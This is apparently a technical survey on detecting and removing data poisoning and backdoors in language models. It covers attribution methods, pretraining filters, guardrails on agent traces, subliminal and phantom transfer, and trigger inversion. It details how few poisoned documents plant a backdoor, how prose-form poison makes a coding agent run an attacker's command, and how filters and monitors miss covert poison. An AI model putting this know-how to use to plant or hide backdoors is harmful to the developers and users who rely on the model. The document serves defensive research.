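Computing gradients for 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷), or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single H100 processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about an hour and a half. A trillion-token corpus would require about 4 × 10²² operations, which would take the same processor more than three years, or 1,000 of them a little over a day. One pass of training over the corpus takes about as much computation, since training also computes a gradient for every token. Storage is a smaller problem. If the defender compresses each gradient to 8,192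 numbers, as Pan and colleagues do, the corpus's two billion examples would need about 33 terabytes.

The defender can reuse stored gradients for later queries. But some methods compute gradients at many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and each checkpoint adds another full pass. In *Influcoder* (2026), Kachler, Sileo and Denis timed several methods on 10,000 examples with a 1-billion-parameter model. Simple gradient similarity took 23 minutes, and LESS, a widely used version that combines checkpoints, took 80 minutes. Comparing representations, which requires no gradients, took less than four minutes.

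To save computing time, Reddy and colleagues drop the Hessian, compute gradients for only the last four blocks of the network, and store 64 numbers per layer. They also score the data with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, even when the dataset is for a larger model. Kachler and colleagues train a small text encoder to imitate the gradient rankings. Using the encoder is 35 times faster than computing gradients with a 4-billion-parameter model, but it is much less accurate on data unlike its training data, so it may miss an unfamiliar kind of poison.

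### Tests on planted examples

Pan and colleagues tested their method, DABUF, by adding 97 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations, to about 41,700 other examples. In a second test, they used 65 unsafe pairs from XSTest-Response. They ranked the examples in each dataset by gradient similarity, removed the top 100 and retrained the model.

With Llama-3-8B, 51 of the top 100 examples in the ToxicChat test were unsafe, compared with 46 for Wildguard, the best of the safety classifiers. Wildguard did slightly better on XSTest, with 59 against 57 for Llama-3-8B. The table below shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to held-out prompts.

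| Model and test | Unsafe data included | After removing DABUF's top 100 | After removing Wildguard's top 100 | Ordinary chat data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest | 50% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | 90.0% | 66.7% | 80% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest | 100% | 15% | 20% | 70% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that attribution finds the examples that do the most harm. But the test sets contained only 30 and 20 prompts, so the improvement from 93.3% to 86.7% and the difference between 5% and 15% each amount to two prompts. The large reductions on XSTest are more convincing.

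The poison rate in these results was fairly high, about 0.2%. The ToxicChat ranking caught 53% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 49 of the 41,700 others, a false positive rate of 0.12%. With 250 poisoned examples among 10 million, the same two rates would give about 130 correct flags and 11,750 false ones. The poison also had no trigger, so the model's bad behavior was easy to observe.

In another test, the researchers added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labeled with occupations, and traced 50 biased outputs directly. The planted examples made up 61 of the top 100 for Llama and 67 for Gemma. After retraining, the gap between how often the model recognized male and female physicians fell from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma, the same as without the biased data. In Llama, it fell only from 0.16 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 without the biased data.

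In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) planted opinions on two topics, which is closer to a backdoor. They added 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a dataset of about 1,000 instructions, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The model gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion.

Their method addresses the problem that scores change from one training run to the next. In a small image classifier, simply swapping the order of two training images greatly changed the score of one of them. f-INE therefore measures gradient similarity at 100 checkpoints, using some batches that include the suspect example and some that do not. It then tests how easily a threshold can separate the two sets of measurements. If the threshold has error rates α and β, the score is

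μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Error rates of 50% give a score of 0, and error rates of 16% give a score of about 2.

The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS. One poisoned example was a gentle story about Biden's childhood with a few cynical remarks. f-INE scored it 2.64 and LESS scored it 0.04, because LESS averages over checkpoints and the example stood out at only some of them. But a defender who deleted the top 20% would remove over 200 examples to catch roughly 30 of the 50 poisoned ones, and searching for "Biden" would probably have worked better.

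**Backdoors with fixed triggers.** In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on harmful instructions that ended in triggers such as "sudo mode". They then tried to trace a triggered output back to the training examples with the same trigger. They tested three gradient-based methods, two of which approximate the Hessian, against a simple method that compares representations.

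| Measure | One trigger | Three triggers | Five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods: top-ranked example has the right trigger | 72–82% | 31–52% | 16–43% |
| Gradient methods: share of examples with that trigger found | 73–79% | 21–35% | 18–27% |
| Representations: top-ranked example has the right trigger | 100% | 100% | 96–100% |
| Representations: share of examples with that trigger found | 98–100% | 95–99% | 89–91% |

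The decline from one trigger to five is partly due to the scoring, which counts an example with a different trigger as an error, although a defender would want to remove it too. But the gradient methods clearly lost even with a single trigger.

They did worse when the bad data was rarer. With 20 harmful examples and 20 benign ones, the top-ranked example for Llama-2 was harmful at least 92% of the time. With about 230 benign examples, this fell to between 0.1% and 7%. Ranking by representations still put a harmful example first 98% of the time, but it found only half of the harmful examples for Llama-2 and 16% for the other model, Mistral.

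Kachler and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking when they searched for 66 toxic examples among 10,000. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. LESS scored 0.66, gradient similarity 0.63, and representations 0.40. DataInf, a method that approximates the Hessian, scored 0.15. One possible reason for the disagreement is that LESS uses the cosine, while the simplest method in Li and colleagues' tests multiplies the raw gradients, so examples with large gradients can dominate. A defender cannot assume that a method will work on a new model and dataset without first testing it on planted examples.

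Reddy and colleagues studied data that makes a model less safe without looking harmful. Models fine-tuned on insecure program code sometimes give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers collected such answers, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by comparing their gradients with those of the answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

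Researchers removed the 20% of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe responses. Three small models trained on the rest were more resistant to GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama, and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rates were 47.3% for Qwen, 39% for Llama, and 46% for Olmo. Gradients evidently carry information that reading the examples doesn't reveal. However, nobody had planted poison in Tulu 3, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of an attacker's examples the method would catch.

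### Whether high scores point to the right examples

Attribution methods are hard to check on real training data because nobody knows which examples caused an output. Sindlinger and colleagues created cases where they knew the cause by training one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without sentences containing a grammatical pattern, such as "the boy hurt himself". They kept the test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, then ranked about 5 million training sentences for each test sentence. The models were small and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

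The share of the top ten that contained the pattern reached 86% for sentences like "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts such as a country's capital, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the city and the country. K-FAC was the most consistent method overall, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that approximating the Hessian made little difference.

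A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, but on the other patterns it never beat attribution and usually did worse. Reflexives depend on a few fixed words, much like a backdoor with a fixed-word trigger.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the test sentence. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the scores identify relevant data on average. That is good enough to explain a model's behavior, but a defender who deletes the top-ranked sentences will also delete clean examples. In one of the factual tests, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. If an attacker had planted a false claim about a company, a similar ranking would consist mostly of clean sentences about that company.

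Another problem is that the formula considers only one example at a time. If 100 poisoned examples plant the same backdoor, removing any one of them leaves 99, and the model will probably still have the backdoor. Each removal then has a true effect close to zero, even though removing all 100 would eliminate the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that poison which fails to create a backdoor by itself can do so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format, so an accurate score might be high for clean examples as well.

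Li and colleagues suggest other reasons for the failures they saw. When the Hessian is nearly zero in most directions, as they expect in large models, damping makes its inverse close to a constant, so the correction hardly changes the ranking. Changes in the weights are also a poor measure of changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama-2 moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, whether the data was benign or harmful, but the share of harmful requests it obeyed rose by 0.24 percentage points with the benign data and 90.7 with the harmful data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that leading influence functions, applied directly, do not accurately identify poisoned examples in deep networks.

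Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the defense could design poison with low estimated influence. They did not test their method against such an attacker.

### Whether deleting the examples removes the behavior

Even a relevant example may not be worth deleting. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this on four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most increased or decreased a model's tendency to decline to answer unanswerable questions. They then either deleted these examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubled their weight, and retrained with the rest of the data in the same order.

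Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight did not reliably have the predicted effect. The effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and did not vary consistently with the size of the weight change. Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when they gave an answer.

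The researchers repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model for its refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of such requests, after they changed either the examples that most encouraged refusal or randomly selected ones. The score was 84.1% with the original data.

| Change to the selected examples | Highest-scoring examples | Random examples |
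|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Responses rewritten to discourage refusal | 41.6% | 63.1% |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal reduced refusal slightly less than deleting random examples did. This is a serious problem for a defense whose fourth step is to delete such examples.

Luo and colleagues argue that the scores still identify useful examples, because rewriting those examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. They see deletion as a weak way to use the scores. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) also goes beyond deletion by penalizing a model during training for learning from the examples that most promote toxic language.

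Supporters can also point out that declining to answer is a broad behavior that thousands of examples may teach, so removing 2.5% of the data leaves plenty of others. A backdoor may depend on a few hundred examples. Deletion had large effects in Pan and colleagues' XSTest experiment, and it also helped Reddy and colleagues, who removed 20% of their data. But Pan and colleagues found most of the unsafe examples in the XSTest experiment. On ToxicChat, where they found only about half, Llama remained almost as unsafe as before deletion.

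Rewriting may work well against backdoors. A defender who finds a poisoned example could keep the question, including the trigger, and replace the malicious answer with a normal one. Training on the rewritten example would then teach the model to ignore the trigger, which might counteract poisoned examples that the ranking missed. Luo and colleagues tested rewriting only on declining to answer and refusal, so its effect on backdoors is still unknown.

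## Filtering large datasets by content

Training data attribution requires a known bad output, and on a pretraining corpus it takes about as much computation as training itself. Developers do most of their screening with filters that use only the text. These filters require less computation, and they don't require a trained copy of the model or evidence of an attack. Some are simple rules, such as a minimum length or a list of blocked websites. Others are classifiers or language models that evaluate each example.

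### Filters in a pretraining pipeline

Developers designed most pretraining filters to remove junk, and any poison they catch is a side effect. A typical pipeline for web pages works as follows:

1. Text extraction takes the readable text out of a page's code and drops menus and other boilerplate.
2. Pattern rules discard pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols.
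3. A language classifier discards pages that are not in the wanted language.
4. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages and discards those below a threshold.
5. Deduplication removes extra copies of the same document.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text would get through. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. To avoid touching live sites, they took stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced the existing comments with test text. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

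P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives the filters).

The values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to give a success rate of about 0.13% of attempts. The 5.5% is the share of pages that would pass all three filters. The pattern rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that remained.

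Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compares whole documents and each test comment was on a different page. The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the test comments. Pages with their original comments survived 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between this rate and the rate for pages with test comments.

An attacker can compensate for the removal of 94.5% of the poisoned pages by posting more poisoned content. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate covers only one pipeline, and some sites may block automated comments.

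The effect of other processing steps depends more on the poison's content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Attackers could not insert poison through advertisements, because the stored pages do not include advertisement text. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing versions of a page over time to find new user-submitted text.

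### Guardrail models and agent traces

Guardrail models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. This roughly tests whether a text would teach a model something harmful, which quality classifiers do not do. Boisvert and colleagues used four guardrail models to screen agent traces, which are records of what an agent observed and did. The traces came from τ-Bench, where agents serve customers through software tools, and WebArena, where they use websites. Each cell of the table gives the share of poisoned traces that the guardrail flagged, followed by the share of clean traces it flagged.

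| Guardrail model | WebArena, poisoned directly | τ-Bench, poisoned directly | WebArena, poisoned through websites | τ-Bench, poisoned through a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

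When the attacker edited the dataset directly, no guardrail found more than 8% of the poisoned traces. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rates, but it flagged clean traces even more often than poisoned ones. Customer service records are full of addresses and card numbers, and the guardrail flagged this personal information whether or not anyone was stealing it.

AprielGuard produced the only good result, on traces collected from compromised websites. These traces still contained the hidden instructions that had misled the teacher model, so the guardrails had suspicious text to detect. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard flagged none of the traces, and the researchers believe the same instructions misled these two guardrails too.

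Even AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate on the web dataset would not have stopped the attack. The dataset had 1,242 poisoned examples, all of which had passed two rounds of checking by other language models during data collection. By the paper's count, 372 would remain after filtering, although the detection rate implies about 381. In the experiments with direct poisoning, 225 examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 produced a 99.1% attack success rate. On τ-Bench, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave 158 of 200 poisoned examples, and 100 were enough for a 97.1% success rate. Boisvert and colleagues did not retrain agents on the filtered data, so they inferred the danger of the remaining examples from these runs.

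The poison was hard to spot because each step looked normal. In one τ-Bench trace, a customer asks the agent to check an address. The agent looks up the customer's record, sends it to an outside server, and then completes the request. Agents have legitimate reasons to send data to outside services, such as logging or updating a support ticket. A reader can tell that this transfer had no purpose only by comparing it with the customer's request. The guardrails evaluated inputs and outputs in isolation and could not reliably make that comparison.

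General-purpose language models did better, but inconsistently. In a related test, the researchers used GPT-5 models to judge the actions of finished agents. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini detected every malicious action without a false alarm, while the full GPT-5 detected only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini detected none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. Newer models may be better judges, but a defender would have to test them on the kind of data they would screen.

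### How few poisoned documents are enough

The number of poisoned documents that a filter can safely miss depends on how many the attack needs. Researchers used to express that requirement as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the absolute number matters more.

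They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had 20 training tokens per parameter, and the others had half or double that. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

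The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

For a filter, this means that the required detection rate depends on how much poison the attacker plants. If the attacker plants *N* documents and *m* are too few to create a backdoor, the filter has to catch at least

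1 − *m*/*N*

of them. Taking *m* = 100 from the gibberish experiments, a filter must catch 90% of 1,000 planted documents or 99% of 10,000. The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula, but a larger corpus draws on more sources and so gives the attacker more places to plant text.

The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switches the output from English to German.

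Later training also weakened the poison that Graf and colleagues tested. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from text favoring one company over a competitor. The poison raised the preference for the favored company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the increase and the largest kept 2.6.

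### Poison written as ordinary prose

A backdoor that controls an agent's actions gave the opposite result on model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine.

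The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's own requests without any action by the attacker.

The main measure of the attack's success is Pass@32. For each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, the researchers collected 32 answers from the agent and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer included the malicious command. They argue that this suits a deployed agent because it may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Pass@1 is the share of individual answers that include the command. The table gives both measures after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

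| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, Pass@32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, Pass@1 | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, Pass@32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, Pass@1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 can make a weak backdoor look strong. If every answer had the same chance *p* of containing the command, Pass@32 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³², and the rare string's Pass@1 of 1.8% would give a Pass@32 of 44%. The measured Pass@32 was only 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small share of the prompts. The file path is dangerous by either measure, because about half of the 4-billion-parameter model's individual answers contained the command.

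Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, although results varied widely between runs. With the file path trigger, Pass@32 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. These results may differ from Graf and colleagues' because ordinary chat training can shift a general preference between companies, but clean data that never includes the trigger provides no training signal to remove the backdoor.

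This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% was around half a million documents. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs, including one with the 4-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, that model reached a Pass@32 of 1.4% in a single run. The number of documents needed for one behavior may therefore stay nearly constant across model sizes, but a defender can't assume that the same number applies to a more complex behavior.

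Hu and colleagues compared poisoned documents that looked like chat transcripts of the malicious behavior with ordinary technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. With a file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model had a Pass@32 of 3.2% after training on the transcripts and 92.7% after training on the prose. A filter that removes chat transcripts from web data would therefore stop only the less effective form of the poison. The file path also contains no unusual string that a filter could search for.

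The researchers conclude that filtering would be difficult, but they did not run any filters on their poison. They added it to FineWeb, which had already been quality-filtered, so the experiment does not show how many of the poisoned documents those filters would have removed. Every poisoned document linked the trigger to the same web address, so a filter that compares documents might notice an unfamiliar address appearing in commands across many unrelated pages. Such a filter would need a way to recognize legitimate installation instructions, which also repeat addresses.

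### Data that looks clean to any reader

Even a filter that understood every example perfectly could not find some kinds of poison. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful traits can also spread this way. According to Nature Asia's summaries of the peer-reviewed version (*Nature*, April 2026), students of a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

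Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model, so an attacker would need to know which model the developer plans to fine-tune and have access to it. The training method also seems to matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Clarke and colleagues observed the effect when they trained all the weights, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared later in training.

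**Transfer between different models.** *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a shared base model. A teacher model gave short answers to ordinary requests while under instructions to favor a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers deleted every answer in which a pattern rule or a language model could detect the target. Students from other model families, trained on the remaining answers, still came to favor it. Even when told exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, a language model flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the effect in most cases but did not reliably remove it.

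Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering also failed here. These methods look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, but in the main experiments every example was poisoned. The main limitation is that an attacker would need to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of poison, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the version with a trigger, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. Knowing who produced the data may therefore protect a developer better than inspecting its content.

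Clarke and colleagues found a poison that worked only when diluted with clean data, an effect they call "homeopathic learning". They told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user named Michael. The lists it produced contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

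Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that it must be the name. A simple regression model expresses this as

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)),

where *L* is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives 0.76.

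The experiments support three conditions:

- **A trigger.** When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried.
- **Similar clean data.** Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions also reduced the rate to zero. Replacing half of them only weakened the effect.
- **Enough poison.** Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, and the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand among 30,000 examples in total.

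The effect also occurs without hidden signals from a teacher. Fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names, each requested by "Michael", made Qwen3-8B adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised the rate to 71.9%. The language-model experiments used only two small models and did not cover pretraining. Clean data can weaken a trait that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped subliminal learning.

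A developer could therefore fine-tune a test model on a supplier's data alone, find no backdoor, and still get one after mixing that data with other data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as its own templates or tags, before mixing, though they have not tested this.

### Measuring a filter with planted poison

Content filters work against poison that leaves visible traces. Before testing their own attack, Draganov and colleagues ran two filters on datasets with known poison. One searched for words that were unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset, and the other used a language model as a judge. For the second and third rows of the table, the filters had information about the attack.

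| Test data | Word frequency: poison flagged | Word frequency: clean flagged | Judge: poison flagged | Judge: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an invented trigger word | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |
| Poisoned examples about Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| *Phantom Transfer*, four targets | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

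In the last row, the word filter flagged about 5% of the covert poison, but nearly as much of a clean dataset made the same way. The judge flagged the clean dataset more often.

A developer can run a similar test on their own pipeline:

1. Write or collect several kinds of harmless test poison, such as rare trigger words, false claims in ordinary prose and agent traces with an unnecessary step. Label every item so that it can be found again.
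2. Insert the items into a copy of the raw data, before the first filter. A test that starts with extracted text would miss whatever extraction removes.
3. Run the pipeline and count the survivors after each stage, separately for each kind of poison.
4. Run matching clean items through the same stages. If they survive equally often, as the ordinary comments nearly did in Graf and colleagues' test, the filter is not responding to the poison.
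5. Train a small model on the survivors, mixed with the clean data that the final model will use, and test whether the backdoor works.

A small test cannot rule out a low miss rate, even if the filter catches every poisoned document in it. If a filter misses a fraction *p* of similar documents, the chance that it catches all *n* in the test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. A filter that catches all of 300 test documents could still miss 1% of similar poison. At that rate, about 250 of 25,000 planted documents would get through. Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 test documents. The result also applies only to the kinds of poison in the test, and an attacker who can run the same filters can keep rewriting a document until it passes.

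## Recovering the trigger from a trained model

Data filters miss some poison, and many defenders never see the training data. A defender who has the finished model can still use trigger inversion to search for the trigger. Researchers first made this work on image classifiers, where the search is much easier than in language models.

### The smallest patch that changes the label

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) studied backdoors in which a small mark on any image makes the model give it the attacker's label. Making a clean model call every photograph a cat requires changing a large part of each picture, but changing a few pixels is enough if the model has a backdoor for "cat". The method therefore measures, for each label, how small a change will make the model give every image that label.

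A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the new colors, and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying the trigger to an image *x* gives

*A*(*x*, *m*, Δ) = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label *y*, the defender uses a set of clean images to find the *m* and Δ that minimize

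ℓ(*y*, *f*(*A*(*x*, *m*, Δ))) + λ|*m*|.

Here *f* is the model and ℓ measures how far its prediction is from *y*. The second term, |*m*|, is the sum of the mask values, which is the size of the patch. The number λ balances the two aims, and the method adjusts it so that the patch changes the label of more than 99% of the images. Colors and mask values can vary continuously, so the defender can use gradient descent. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean images, which need not come from the training set.

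The defender now has one patch per label and must decide whether any of them is abnormally small. The standard deviation is a poor yardstick for this because a single extreme value inflates it. Wang and colleagues instead use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the scale match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The method reports a label as a backdoor target if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

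Suppose a model has ten labels with patch sizes of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and their median is 5. The first label has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.8, far above the threshold of 2. The second label has an index of only 1.3. The patch of 20 is just 2.8 ordinary standard deviations below the mean.

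The test compares the labels with one another, which can mislead the defender in two ways. If the smallest patch in this example were 84 instead of 20, its index would be 2.2 and the method would flag its label, although 84 is hardly smaller than 90. If five of the ten labels had backdoors with patches of 20, the median would fall to about 60 and the index of those five labels to 0.7, so the method would flag none of them.

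Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The method also identified the correct target label each time, although in a face model with 1,283 labels it wrongly flagged 23 others. Searching every label of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping the search early for unpromising labels reduced this to 1.3 hours.

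The recovered patches changed the label of at least 97.5% of images, but in two of the models the patch was much smaller than the attacker's trigger and in a different part of the image. In one case, its mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. The researchers could still use the recovered patches to repair the models. They added the patches to correctly labeled images and trained the models on those images for one pass, after which the original triggers worked at most 6.7% of the time.

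An attacker can defeat the outlier test with a larger trigger. In 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out from the patches for clean labels. The test also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, although the search still recovered a correct trigger for each.

A small patch can force a label even if nobody planted it. Neural networks are vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that make a model misclassify almost any image. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that searching for these perturbations minimizes the same loss as Neural Cleanse, and shows recovered "triggers" with near-perfect success for classes that were never poisoned. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the patch that forced the label "airplane" looked like an airplane. A working trigger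 is therefore evidence of a weakness in the model, but the defender needs further evidence to show that an attacker planted it. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch.

### Why the search is harder for text

Gradient descent cannot change a token gradually, as it can a color, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". The gradient can only indicate which tokens might be worth swapping, and the search has to try those swaps one by one. Trying every possible string is feasible only for the shortest triggers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000³, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, strings of three tokens. A defender who tested a thousand strings per second would need about 66,000 years, and a proper test of each string takes many prompts.

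The defender also doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model write. Neural Cleanse can try each label in turn, but a language model has no fixed list of outputs. Even with an older model's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible outputs of seven tokens.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried searching for the trigger and the output together. They backdoored a Llama-2-7B model so that the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" made it produce a fixed sentence defending animal cruelty. The search adjusted a candidate trigger until many different prompts led to the same next token, took that token as part of the output, and moved on to the next one. Each new token made the earlier ones harder to keep, and the loss fluctuated. After 1,000 steps, all four search algorithms they tried had a loss of around 4.5. None found the true trigger and output, which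 would have given a loss of 0.1.

### Searching for the attacker's output instead

Shen and colleagues therefore designed BAIT to search only for the attacker's chosen output and ignore the trigger. Suppose the attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever the trigger is present. The model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, but it also learns to predict each word of the sentence from the words before it, which it can do without the trigger. If the defender supplies the first word or two of the sentence after an ordinary question, a backdoored model tends to complete it.

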